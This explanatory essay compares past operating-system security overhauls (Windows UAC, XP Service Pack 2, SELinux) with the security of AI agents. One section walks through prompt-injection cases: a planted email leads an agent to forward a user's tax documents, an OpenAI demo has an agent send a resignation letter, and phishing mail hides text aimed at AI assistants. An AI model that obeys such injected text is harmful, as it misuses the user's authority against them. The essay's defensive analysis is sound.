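# Lessons from past operating system security overhauls for platforms that run AI agents

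## Security boundaries, and the cost of adding one to an existing system

Desktop operating systems such as Windows, macOS and Linux began with loose rules about what one program could do to another. Vendors have spent about twenty-five years tightening such rules on machines already full of software, whose users were accustomed to how it worked. That effort produced User Account Control, the Windows dialog that appears before a program gains administrator rights, and the Android dialogs that appear before an app uses the camera. Microsoft, Apple and Google are now changing the rules again for AI agents, software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf.

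An overhaul of this kind adds a security boundary, which is a line the vendor promises to defend between code or data with different levels of trust. The vendor also promises to repair the boundary when someone crosses it.

### How an operating system keeps programs apart

Each running program, called a process, gets its own memory, and the processor blocks attempts to reach outside it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can reach all memory and hardware. Every other program has to go through the kernel to open a file or send data over the network, so the kernel enforces most of the system's rules. An attacker who gets code into the kernel can ignore those rules.

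User accounts separate people from one another. Each file has a list of the accounts that may read or change it, and the kernel checks a process's account against that list when the process tries to open the file. Administrator rights override most of these restrictions. As Microsoft explained in a TechNet article on User Account Control, an administrator can read and modify any part of the system, including other users' code and data. A program gains these rights through a step called elevation.

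With code signing, a developer or vendor attaches a cryptographic signature to a program so that the system can verify who released it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the program behaves well. Much of its value is that the vendor can revoke the signature if the program turns out to be harmful. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) gives this as the reason for requiring agents to be signed.

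A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, devices and network addresses that a program can reach. Unlike a user account, it can separate two programs that the same person runs, which is the separation desktop computers lacked.

### What a text editor can read

Suppose a user opens a shopping list in an unsandboxed text editor. The editor runs under the user's account, so the kernel lets it open the list, and would also let it open the user's tax return or private letters. The kernel checks only whether the account may read the file, not whether the user wanted the editor to read it.

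A program with ambient authority can use all the rights of the user who started it, without asking for any of them. This is convenient and harmless if the program is a trustworthy text editor. But if the editor contains a malicious add-on, the attacker can copy all the user's files without a further break-in. A sandboxed editor can instead receive only the file the user picks in a dialog run by the operating system.

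Taking away a program's administrator rights does little about ambient authority. In *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* (2007), Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich described a tool that started programs on Windows XP without those rights. The programs still ran as the user, so they could read and write all the user's files and inject code into the user's other programs, which still had administrator rights. Russinovich recommended the tool anyway, because so few people used it that malware authors hadn't bothered to write code to get around it.

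### What Microsoft counts as a boundary

Several of the mechanisms above are not security boundaries, or are boundaries only in some places. Microsoft lists its boundaries in the *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, which it first published in 2018 and last revised in October 2024. It defines a boundary as a "logical separation" that keeps the code and data of more trusted parts of a system apart from those of less trusted ones, and it names ten. For example, a process without administrator rights must not be able to read or alter the kernel. One user must not reach another user's data without authorisation. A program in an AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for apps, must not reach anything its container does not allow. Other boundaries cover processes, logon sessions, the network, the web browser and virtual machines.

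Microsoft normally issues a security update for a reported flaw if the flaw violates the intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, by default, it leaves the flaw for a later version of Windows.

Microsoft does not treat the step from administrator to kernel as a security boundary, since an administrator can already switch off protections and uninstall updates. It classes User Account Control as "defense-in-depth", a category of features that help but have known limits, and does not promise by default to fix ways around them. Address space layout randomisation is in the same category. It puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who has found a flaw in the program must also work out where to aim. A way around this protection does not, on its own, lead to a security update.

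A mechanism is not a security boundary just because it is hard to bypass. Russinovich described an attack on Windows Vista in which a program with few rights plants data in shared memory that a program with more rights will later open. The attacker needs inside knowledge of the second program, and the user has to start things in the right order. Russinovich concluded that because the attack was possible, however remote the chance, the mechanism was not a boundary and the attack did not count as a bug.

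When Microsoft calls a protection a security boundary, it is therefore committing to repair flaws in it, but only "where commercially reasonable", and it reserves the right to decide otherwise. A protection on the list may still need a patch every month, while one left off may stop most attacks for years, so only the record of attacks and repairs can show how well a protection has held.

### Why a late boundary breaks working software

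Programmers rely on what a system lets them do, even when its manual recommends otherwise. Windows 95 and 98 had no user security model, according to Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*. Windows XP did have accounts with fewer rights, but people needed administrator rights even to change the time zone or install a printer, and many applications checked that the user was in the administrators group before they would run. *Lesson 2*, Desai's training text on User Account Control, traces this to the early days of desktop computing, when developers took full control of the machine for granted. Removing that control could make their programs fail or return errors to users who had done nothing new.

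A bookkeeping program might save its settings in its own installation folder and work this way for ten years. Then a new version of the operating system makes that folder read-only for ordinary users, so that malware can't tamper with the programs in it, and the bookkeeping program stops with an error. No one could have found a mistake in its code under the old rules.

Vendors that add a security boundary to an existing system usually leave gaps in it. Russinovich acknowledged that Vista's designers opened paths through their new barriers for compatibility and ease of use. In a recorded talk, *Windows Security Boundaries*, he gave those same two pressures as the reason boundaries are much harder to define than they look. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) compares the history of internet security with that of the Model Context Protocol, a newer standard for connecting AI models to tools. It finds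 the same pattern in network protocols, where continued support for old, insecure versions can itself give attackers a way in.

Adding a security boundary burdens developers and users, most of whom did not ask for the change. Developers have to rewrite and retest their programs without gaining a new feature to sell. If a developer has gone out of business, the program may stay broken. Users lose tools or start to see permission prompts, the system dialogs in which they allow or refuse a program's access.

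Administrators have to find out what will break before their colleagues do. Microsoft's *Windows message center* gives a small example. Windows is beginning to require authentication codes on Common Log File System files, which programs use to keep logs. For 90 days, Windows adds the codes automatically whenever a program opens a log file. After that it enforces the rule, and an administrator must use the command line to authenticate any file that no program opened in time.

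Antivirus and monitoring products often depend on the same deep access to the system that attackers want, so a boundary that blocks attackers also blocks these products unless the operating system vendor builds a replacement interface.

The benefit to weigh against these costs is hard to see and spread over everyone an attack would otherwise have hit. *From TCP/IP to MCP* adds that people used to the cost of an insecure product may refuse to pay extra for a secure one, even if they would have paid the full price had the insecure one never existed. That is a reason not to wait, although the argument comes from economics and the history of protocols, and operating system vendors, unlike protocol designers, can ship the change to everybody in an update.

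### An agent that reads the mail

Like the text editor, an AI agent runs with the user's rights, but it adds a new difficulty. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to search a mailbox or write a file. The surrounding software gives the model a text containing the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The model produces a tool call, the software executes it and adds the result to the same text, and the model rereads the whole text to choose its next step.

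Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise their unread mail. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this can go wrong. One of the unread messages is from an attacker and tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The agent has to open the message to summarise it, which adds the attacker's text to the model's context after the user's request. If the model treats that text as an instruction, it makes one tool call to find the tax documents and another to send them. The system checks each call, but both pass because the account is allowed to read those files and send mail.

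The user granted those rights, and the attacker chose how to use them without stealing a password or breaking from one process into another. The hostile passage is a prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that an AI agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. OpenAI published a demonstration in which a user asked its browser agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Criminals have begun to try the technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had analysed phishing mail with hidden text meant for AI assistants, which could make an assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not give the size of the campaign.

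The problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to its own directory so it could keep usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

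Hardy concluded that the compiler acted on authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using to open a given file. Each permission added to the rules opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each added restriction broke legitimate programs. The test for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy preferred to give the compiler a capability for each file, a token that both identifies the file and carries the right to write to it. A user without rights to the billing file would then have had no token to pass to the compiler.

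Some recent papers use "confused deputy" more broadly than Hardy did. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) stays close to his usage and reserves the term for an agent that has more rights than the user who commands it. For example, an employee without access to the salary database might get the figures through an agent that has access. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to any agent that injected text steers into using legitimate authority for an attacker's ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes a request that the attacker in effect initiates and the agent carries out with the user's authority. The mail example fits only the wider sense, which is more useful here because ambient authority makes the example possible.

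Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that a language model can be. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and developers can prevent this by telling the database in advance which part is data. A model has no such division, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what it can do once confused. This is containment, which means running an agent inside limits that other software enforces and the agent cannot change. OpenAI puts more hope in training models to resist, and reports progress, but concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Since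 neither expects a complete fix, there is a strong case for limits outside the model, however much training helps.

Vendors already tend to judge reported flaws by what an attacker can achieve with them. GitHub pays no reward for a report that only shows untrusted text steering its coding agent; the researcher has to show a concrete result, such as the agent reaching a repository outside its assignment. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical when it lets an attacker take another user's data with no click required.

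### Three questions, and the figures that bear on them

To assess any of these overhauls, we need to know whether the protection held, whether software kept working, and whether people left the protection on. It is easy to do well on two of the three. A boundary with enough exceptions won't break software or annoy users, but it will protect very little. A strict boundary can hold perfectly, but only on the few machines whose owners tolerate it. Even a clean security record deserves some suspicion. Russinovich's XP tool had one mainly because hardly anyone was attacking it.

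Vendors and researchers publish several kinds of adoption figure, and they are not interchangeable.

| Figure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Installed base | How many devices have the feature at all | People get it with a new computer, and may have switched it off |
| Share of users who leave it on | Whether people tolerate it | Many never open the settings, and on a managed device, whose settings an organisation controls, they may have no choice |
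| Prompts per session | How often the boundary interrupts people | The number falls when developers fix their programs, and also when the vendor relaxes the rule |
| Refusal rate | Whether some people use the prompt to say no | A low rate fits harmless requests as well as habituation, the tendency to approve a repeated prompt without reading it |
| Share of apps converted | How far developers have adapted | A count gives an abandoned game the weight of a web browser, and a converted app may still hold broad exceptions |

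The average number of prompts per session can hide the users who see the most. If 90 of 100 computers show no prompts in a session and the other ten show five each, the average is half a prompt. Those ten may well belong to the developers and administrators whose complaints decide whether the feature is kept.

Even figures of this quality are scarce for AI agents, and people often use measures of popularity instead. Pirch and colleagues cite more than 360,000 GitHub stars, as of May 2026, for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. A star is a bookmark on a code-sharing site, so the count indicates interest in the project but not how many people run the agent or which files they let it read.

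## 2001 to 2009: User Account Control on Windows

Windows XP, released in 2001, was the first version of Windows to bring accounts with limited rights to most home users, but few people used them. XP's setup program steered people towards an administrator account, and Johansson estimated in *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* that over 90 percent of Windows users ran with administrator rights. Any malicious program those users opened could take over the whole computer.

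Working without administrator rights was hard, often for reasons that had little to do with security. XP had a single right that covered both setting the clock and changing the time zone. The clock matters to security because some network logon protocols depend on it, but the time zone only affects how Windows displays the time. Even companies that had moved their other staff to limited accounts had to let employees who travelled remain administrators so that their calendars would show the right times.

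### Service Pack 2 and the firewall

Microsoft's first big security change to XP did not change these accounts. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, switched on a firewall that refuses incoming network connections unless someone has allowed them. An attacker elsewhere on the internet could no longer reach a flawed program just because it was waiting for connections. The firewall also blocked a company's backup server or remote-management console until someone opened a port (a numbered channel for network traffic).

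In August 2004, *Windows XP SP2's Trail of Broken Apps* (Bekker, 2004) reported that Microsoft had published one list of 47 programs that stopped working with the update and another of 38 that behaved differently. The programs that stopped working included Veritas Backup Exec, Symantec's corporate antivirus, and Microsoft's own SQL Server and Visual Studio .NET. Microsoft had also acknowledged problems with several of its products that were on neither list. Barry Goffe, a Microsoft product manager, said the company had spent nine months working with software companies on compatibility, but that some programs would inevitably break because Microsoft would not compromise on security.

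According to Microsoft's *Applications Affected by Windows XP Service Pack 2*, most of the programs that stopped working after the update only needed someone to open ports by hand, and a firewall that blocked unknown connections was doing what a secure system should. That was an easy repair for someone with one broken game, but a company with thousands of computers first had to find the affected ones. The research firm AssetMetrix compared the software on more than 44,000 company computers with Microsoft's lists and found a listed program on 10.3 percent of them, according to CRN's *SP2 Said To Cause Problems In 10 Percent of Windows XP PCs*. AssetMetrix called this an "opportunity" for a problem, since a listed program may never cause one. Still, in a survey covered by *Enterprise Foot-Dragging on XP SP2*, half of US businesses expected the update to disrupt them.

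The update spread quickly at first. Microsoft distributed 106 million copies in two months, enough for about 40 percent of XP users (*Microsoft 106 Million Downloads of Windows XP SP2*, Redmond Channel Partner, 2004). Companies were slower to install it, and Microsoft had given them a tool that blocked automatic delivery for 240 days. Shortly before that period ended, *Slow Corporate Rollout for Windows XP SP2* (Bekker, 2005) reported on a second AssetMetrix study, which found the update on only 24 percent of XP desktops at 251 North American companies. Forty percent of the companies were actively avoiding it, and about half had no policy. Yet in a Microsoft survey that February, 77 percent of 800 business customers had committed to installing it within six months.

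By July 2005, Microsoft had distributed 218 million copies of SP2, equal to 58.8 percent of XP installations by an estimate cited in *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (Bekker, 2005). The number of copies can understate or overstate installations, because a company can install one copy on a thousand computers and a home user may never install theirs. That December, a Microsoft executive said the installation rate was just under 70 percent overall but only in the 50s in Spain and Korea, according to *Microsoft: XP SP2 Adoption Lags Overseas* (Naraine, 2005). Sixteen months after its release, about three in ten XP computers still lacked the free update, even though users could repair most of what it broke.

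### What Vista changed

Service Pack 2 did little to limit what a malicious program could do once a user had opened it with administrator rights. Microsoft tackled this problem in Windows Vista, which went on sale to the public in January 2007, by introducing User Account Control (UAC). UAC is a set of changes to Windows, and the prompt is only the most visible of them. Its goal, according to Russinovich in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, was to let people work with the rights of a standard user, Microsoft's name for an account without administrator rights.

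Microsoft also audited the operations that required administrator rights and opened many of the harmless ones to all users, without a prompt. On Vista, a standard user can change the time zone, set up a protected wireless connection or adjust the power settings.

When an administrator logs on to Windows Vista, the system creates two access tokens. A token is the kernel's record of the account a process runs under, along with that account's groups and privileges. One token has full rights, and the other keeps only five minor privileges, such as shutting down the computer. Programs start with the reduced token unless the user approves an elevation.

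Windows keeps the administrators group in the reduced token but marks it so that it can only be used to deny access. Suppose a file's rules deny access to administrators and allow it for the accounting department. If Windows deleted the administrators group from the reduced token, an administrator who worked in accounting could open the file with the reduced token but not with the full one.

Because both tokens belong to the same account, the reduced token alone would have had the same weakness as Russinovich's XP tool: malware could inject code into the user's programs that ran with full rights. Vista therefore gives every process an integrity level of low, medium, high or system. Ordinary programs run at medium and elevated ones at high. Before the kernel checks the access list of a file or other object, it compares levels, and by default it blocks a process from writing to anything above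 its own level. It also blocks a process from reading the memory of a higher-level process, which may contain passwords. Windows also stops lower-level programs from sending simulated clicks and keystrokes to higher-level windows.

Internet Explorer used the low integrity level for its Protected Mode. Malware that took over the browser could not change the user's settings or set itself to run at startup, but it could still read the user's documents.

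Windows also has to work out which programs need elevation. Programs written for Vista carry a manifest, a short embedded file that states the rights they need. Older programs have no manifest, so Windows guesses by looking for "setup", "install" or "update" in the program's name and for byte sequences typical of common installation tools. It also consults a database of known programs.

When a program needs elevation, Windows shows the prompt over a dimmed screenshot on a separate "secure desktop" that only the system account can reach. This prevents the user's other programs from altering the prompt, for example by painting a trusted company's name over the real publisher. An administrator just clicks Continue, but a standard user has to enter an administrator's password, which malware can collect by showing a convincing fake of the dialog. Windows can require the user to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete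 first, which malware can't intercept or simulate, but Microsoft left this requirement off by default.

### One old program, from launch to prompt

Suppose the bookkeeping program from the earlier example dates from 2002 and keeps its settings in its installation folder, C:\Program Files\Ledger. When a user double-clicks its icon on Vista, Windows starts it without a prompt, with the reduced token and at medium integrity, because it has no manifest, isn't in the database and doesn't look like an installer. Because it is also 32-bit, Windows marks it as a legacy process.

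When the user changes the currency, the program tries to write the file settings.ini to its own folder, where standard users may not write. A Windows driver that monitors all file operations redirects the write to VirtualStore, a private folder in the user's profile, and the program receives a report of success. When the program next reads settings.ini, Windows looks in VirtualStore first and checks the real folder only if the file isn't there. Windows similarly redirects most of the program's attempts to write to the shared part of the registry, the Windows database of settings.

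Some old programs need more help because they check whether the user is an administrator and quit if not. Microsoft wrote small compatibility fixes called shims for these programs. One shim makes the check pass whether or not the user is an administrator.

A month later the user downloads LedgerUpdate.exe, which has to replace the bookkeeping program itself. Windows doesn't redirect writes to files with executable extensions, because each user could then end up with a private copy of the program that an administrator's updates would never reach. Since the downloaded file's name contains "update", Windows treats it as an installer. The screen dims, and a dialog lists the publisher as unidentified, with an orange stripe to mark unsigned software. If the user clicks Continue, Windows starts the updater with the full token at high integrity, and it can write to the real folder. If the user refuses,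 the launch fails with an access-denied error.

Redirection keeps the bookkeeping program working with no effort from its developer, but it has side effects. Two people who share the computer get separate copies of settings.ini, which is fine for a currency setting but bad for accounts kept in the same folder. If somebody starts the program as an administrator, redirection switches off, and the program opens the old file without the recent changes. Microsoft also withheld redirection from 64-bit programs and programs with a Vista manifest, so developers couldn't keep relying on it as they modernised their software.

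### What Microsoft's figures showed

In October 2008, Microsoft published data on UAC in its "Engineering Windows 7" blog, largely from customers who had agreed to share information about how they used Windows. According to Fathi's *User Account Control*, 775,312 different programs caused a prompt in Vista's first several months, counting an installer and the program it installs separately. In August 2008, the number was 168,149, or 78 percent lower. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50 to 33 percent. A session runs from logon to logoff or for 24 hours, whichever is shorter.

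Developers had clearly changed their programs, but probably by less than the 78 percent figure suggests. The earlier count covers several months. If the later one covers August alone, it would be lower even if no program had changed, since people run fewer different programs in one month than in several. But growth in the number of Vista users should have raised the count. Sessions with prompts may also have fallen because, as Fathi acknowledged, people install software and change settings most when a computer is new.

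Windows itself caused about 40 percent of all prompts, even though Microsoft was telling other companies to change their software. Windows components made up 17 of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts in the original Vista and 29 after Vista's first service pack, partly because other companies had reduced their prompts.

Home users with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of prompts in the original Vista and 91 percent after the service pack. These rates alone don't prove that users approved prompts out of habit, since most prompts follow an action the user has just chosen. A lab study that Fathi described provides stronger evidence, because only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a UAC dialog, and some didn't remember having seen one. With the dialogs redesigned for Windows 7, 83 percent could explain the prompt, so wording and layout had caused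 much of the confusion.

Fathi said that some "power users" had switched UAC off, but didn't say how many. David Cross, a manager on the team that developed UAC, told a security conference in April 2008 that 88 percent of Vista users had it on and that 66 percent of sessions had no prompts, as CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) reported. The 88 percent is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, because the setting was hard to find and companies often controlled it for their staff. Some of the other 12 percent hadn't made a choice either. Johansson complained that shops were selling computers with UAC already disabled.

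Fewer people took the further step of working in a standard account. Russinovich had advised anyone who wanted the guarantees of a security boundary to use a standard account every day and switch to a separate administrator account when needed. Most home users never set up a second account, and 75 percent of computers had only one account, which had administrator rights.

### Fewer infections, and the small part prompts played

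Vista computers had far fewer infections than XP computers. *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Rains) reported that in the first half of 2007, Microsoft's removal tool cleaned malware from 60 percent fewer computers running Vista than running XP with Service Pack 2. Two years later, *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 7* (Boscovich, Campana and colleagues, 2009) reported that the infection rate for Vista with Service Pack 1 was 61.9 percent lower than for XP with Service Pack 3.

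Vista's security gains are hard to credit to the prompts because Vista changed much else at the same time. It added address space layout randomisation, Protected Mode and a better firewall, and its 64-bit version restricted third-party code in the kernel. The reduced token also helped even when nobody read a dialog. Russinovich pointed out in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that malware authors had assumed their victims were administrators, so most malware failed to work properly without administrator rights.

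Another comparison in the 2007 figures further weakens the case for the prompts. Rains reported 91.5 percent less malware on Vista than on XP with no service pack. If that figure and the 60 percent are on the same scale, XP with Service Pack 2 had about a fifth of the infections of XP without it. Service Pack 2, a free update with no elevation prompts, would then have cut infections by more than the move from Service Pack 2 to Vista did. Boscovich and colleagues cautioned that people who install service packs may also maintain their computers better and be more careful about what they open, which would explain some of the gap.

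Microsoft came closest to isolating the effect of the prompts while developing Windows 7. It gave half of a group of ordinary users the Vista behaviour and the other half a quieter version that didn't ask about changes to Windows settings. In *Update on UAC*, DeVaan reported "no meaningful difference" in malware between the two halves, but didn't give the number of participants. In a small or short trial, few people would have met any malware, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Later figures are consistent with that finding, however. According to Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Has Twice the Infections of Windows 7*, Microsoft found infections in the first half of 2012 on about 5 in every 1,000 Vista computers and on between 3 and 5 in every 1,000 running Windows 7, which had the quieter behaviour by default. The rate for XP was 9.5 in every 1,000.

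Newer versions of Windows probably had lower infection rates than XP because they blocked more malware, not because they encountered less. Microsoft (2013) reported that all supported versions encountered malware at similar rates in the first half of 2013, on between 12 and 20 percent of computers, yet XP's infection rate was six times that of Windows 8. The data can't show which protection was responsible, and User Account Control's prompts are not a strong candidate.

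Vista never overtook XP in use while it was Microsoft's current version, and people put much of the blame on the prompts. But there were other reasons to stay on XP. Many printers and other devices needed new drivers, older computers ran Vista poorly, and Vista cost money, whereas Service Pack 2 had been free. People who disliked only the prompts could turn them off, and on Cross's figures most didn't. The prompts may have done more harm to Vista's reputation among people who had never used it. Windows 7 was better received, but that doesn't show how much the prompts were to blame, because drivers and hardware had also improved by then.

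### A design failure, or a heavy hammer

Vista users had complained about the prompts from the beginning, and Apple mocked the prompts in a television commercial, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008). One user told Microsoft's feedback panel about being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". Another found the constant questions annoying but liked that the children now had to ask for a password.

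Much of the case for calling UAC a design failure comes from Microsoft's own staff. Fathi admitted that the dialogs were hard to understand. People who downloaded and ran a program with Internet Explorer often got two warnings in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC. Microsoft also oversold UAC. Johansson noted that the company's Vista security guide presented it as the main defense against malware, although it neither stopped malware nor was meant to. Users who believed the guide would have found that nearly every warning was about something harmless, and would have had good reason to stop reading them.

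"The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users. I'm serious," Cross said at the conference in April 2008. Microsoft wanted people to stop running as administrators and developers to stop requiring it, and "needed a heavy hammer" to change their habits. A program that demanded administrator rights would irritate its customers, who would complain to its developer. Johansson described the same plan more gently, saying that as developers fixed their programs, prompts would become rarer and users would be more likely to think about the ones that remained.

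By that standard UAC worked, at least in part. Developers had to assume for the first time that their customers' programs would start without administrator rights, and the telemetry suggests that a great many adapted. The prompts kept people on the reduced token by making it bearable to use. Vista could have applied the same pressure to developers without prompts, by letting programs that needed administrator rights fail. But Russinovich argued that if users had been forced to change accounts for administrative work, most would have switched to the administrator account once and stayed there. Developers would then have had no reason to change their programs.

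The prompts were a poorly targeted way to pressure other software companies, though. Two in five came from Windows itself, so complaints to those companies could not have removed them. Microsoft's developer tools also set a poor example. Visual Studio 2005 Service Pack 1 told programmers to run it as an administrator, which Johansson said was necessary only for certain tasks. The users annoyed by the prompts could not fix the software that caused them. They could learn to click Continue, and that habit remains after the faulty programs are fixed or replaced.

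### The Windows 7 retreat

Windows 7, released in 2009, kept most of UAC but prompted users less often. Vista had offered a choice between all prompts and none, and Windows 7 added two settings in between. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, the default setting prompted users when other programs tried to make changes to the computer, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. DeVaan's trial had found that people became irritated once they saw more than two prompts in a session. This happened in one session in 6.7 with the Vista behaviour and in one in 24 with the new default.

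To remove these prompts, Microsoft let some of its own programs elevate automatically. Such a program must carry the signature reserved for code that ships with Windows and sit in a folder that standard users can't modify. In most cases, its manifest must also request automatic elevation. Microsoft left out the command prompt because any developer could have used it to run scripts with administrator rights.

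Users had been asking since the Vista beta for a way to add their own trusted programs to the list, but Microsoft refused. Russinovich explained that developers would use their installers, which need only one elevation, to add their programs to the list, and would then never fix them. Microsoft therefore kept pressing other companies to fix their programs while exempting its own.

Under the new default in the public beta, changing UAC's own setting produced no prompt because it counted as a Windows setting, so a malicious script could imitate the user's keystrokes and switch UAC off. DeVaan replied in February 2009 that this was not a vulnerability, because the script would already have to be running on the computer. Readers commented that they wanted only one extra prompt, for changes to UAC itself. Microsoft gave way within days, and its *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced that changing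 the setting would require elevation and a confirmation, much as changing a password requires the old one. In istartedsomething's *Microsoft changes Windows 7 UAC control* (2009), the blogger who had raised the problem thanked those who had helped publicize it and told beta users to choose the strictest setting until the correction arrived.

That correction left a deeper weakness in place. The user's ordinary programs, including parts of Windows such as the file manager, all run at medium integrity, and one can plant code in another. Malware that plants code in a Windows program allowed to use automatic elevation can therefore gain administrator rights without a prompt. Russinovich accepted that this was possible but didn't think it justified changing the default. He argued that legitimate developers wouldn't go to such lengths to avoid fixing their software, and that malware could already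 abuse the prompts. For example, it could wait for the user to run an unsigned installer called Setup.exe and substitute a malicious file with the same name, and the dialog would look identical. He concluded that the Windows 7 default was "no more or less secure" against malware than Vista's.

This is consistent with Microsoft's position that UAC was not a security boundary. An early goal for Vista was an impermeable barrier between programs with administrator rights and programs without them, but Microsoft dropped it to preserve usability and compatibility. Elevated programs share the user's settings and extensions with ordinary ones, because people expect their settings to work everywhere, and malware can tamper with anything they share. Closing these routes for malware would have broken a lot of software.

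Later evidence has weakened Russinovich's claim that the two defaults were equivalent. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, wrote in January 2026 that gaining administrator rights silently had not been easy on Vista, where most routes still showed a prompt. Automatic elevation made it easier, and few people change the default. A public collection now lists 81 ways around UAC. Microsoft has closed some of them in major updates without announcing it, and malware regularly uses known ones. A prompt that users approve nine times out of ten is a poor obstacle, but it still lets a suspicious user refuse. Microsoft kept automatic elevation for more than fifteen years before it offered Administrator Protection, a replacement that it was prepared to treat as a security boundary by fixing ways around it.

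## 2003 to 2014: mandatory access control on Linux and Android

User Account Control lets the user approve any elevation. In the same years, Linux developers were trying a stricter approach called mandatory access control, in which the kernel applies one system-wide policy to every program, even those with administrator rights. The best-known version is Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) released in December 2000 (Edge, 2004, *An introduction to SELinux*). It became part of the standard Linux kernel in 2003. Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, tried SELinux in 2004 but switched it off before the finished release. By 2014, Android was enforcing it on every process.

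### One rule for a web server

On Linux, a file's owner sets its ordinary permissions, and these can't separate two programs running under the same account. The AppArmor project, which makes a rival to SELinux, explains this in *Where Do LSMs Fit?* The administrator account on Linux is called root.

SELinux labels every process with a domain and every file with a type. Most rules in its policy allow a domain to do something to a type, and the kernel refuses anything that no rule allows.

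Suppose a web server runs in the domain httpd_t. Web pages have the type httpd_sys_content_t, and files in people's home directories have the type user_home_t. A simplified rule looks like this:

`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { open read };`

When the server opens a web page, the kernel checks the ordinary permissions first and then looks for an SELinux rule. It finds this one and opens the file. If an attacker takes over the server and tries to read a private letter in a home directory, the ordinary permissions may well allow it, because the owner set them carelessly or because the server runs as root. But SELinux denies any access that no rule allows, and no rule lets httpd_t read user_home_t, so the kernel refuses and logs a denial.

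An SELinux rule can't grant access that the ordinary permissions withhold, so switching SELinux on can only take access away, sometimes in confusing ways. If someone writes a web page in their home directory and moves it to the server's folder, the file normally keeps its old label, so the server can't read it even though its folder and permissions are correct. Visitors then see an error that doesn't mention SELinux.

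An administrator can look for such problems beforehand by using SELinux's "permissive" setting, a log-only mode that records violations of a new rule without blocking them. On most Linux systems an administrator can also rewrite the policy or turn SELinux off, so the policy restricts programs running as root but not an owner determined to remove it.

### Fedora tries to cover everything

Fedora first tried SELinux in a test release of Fedora Core 2, with a "strict" policy that covered the whole system. Testers found hundreds of problems. Red Hat's Dan Walsh recalled that people who had customised their computers in unexpected ways kept running into conflicts (*What is SELinux targeted policy?*, 2004). Walters wrote that a high percentage of Fedora's own developers switched SELinux off during that test (*please try SELinux again*, 2004). Some users also distrusted anything from the NSA, a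 worry that Jones dismissed as "bogus paranoia" (*Announcing the third test release of Fedora Core 2*, 2004).

Fedora turned SELinux off by default in its next test release, in April 2004. In the mailing-list thread *Fedora Core 2 and SELinux*, the developer Jeremy Katz said this would keep inexperienced users out of trouble and reduce the support burden. Another participant, Pete Chown, warned that if SELinux interrupted people's work, they would turn it off and probably never try it again, however much the policy improved.

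Stephen Smalley, an SELinux developer at the NSA, then proposed a relaxed policy that would restrict a few network services and leave everything else unrestricted. Bill Rugolsky objected that attackers would target browsers and mail programs, which can reach the user's data. He compared restricting a mail server but not the browser to "double-locking the front door, but leaving the bathroom window open". Smalley replied that Fedora's default settings had already undone much of the strict policy's protection for the browser. Having only one policy was leading to SELinux being off for everyone, and Smalley preferred to have it on everywhere with a choice of two policies.

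Fedora Core 3 adopted this idea later that year as the "targeted" policy and enabled it by default. The policy restricted nine background services, including the web server and the program that sets the clock. Nearly everything else ran in a domain called unconfined_t, where SELinux imposed almost no limits. If the policy interfered with the web server, an administrator could turn it off for that service and keep it on for the other eight.

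Writing rules for even nine services took a lot of work. In *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (2004), Edge found that the rules for the clock program had separate entries for its files, its network port, its source of random numbers and its right to change its own priority. Red Hat supported only the targeted policy in the commercial version that followed, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4.

Rugolsky's objection still applied. In 2005 a user complained to Walsh that an intruder could destroy personal files despite SELinux. Walsh compared the system to a house where each door and window now led to a vault, so an intruder who got through one couldn't reach the rest of the house. His analogy fairly described the services that SELinux restricted, but SELinux did not restrict the user's browser.

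### How many people turned it off

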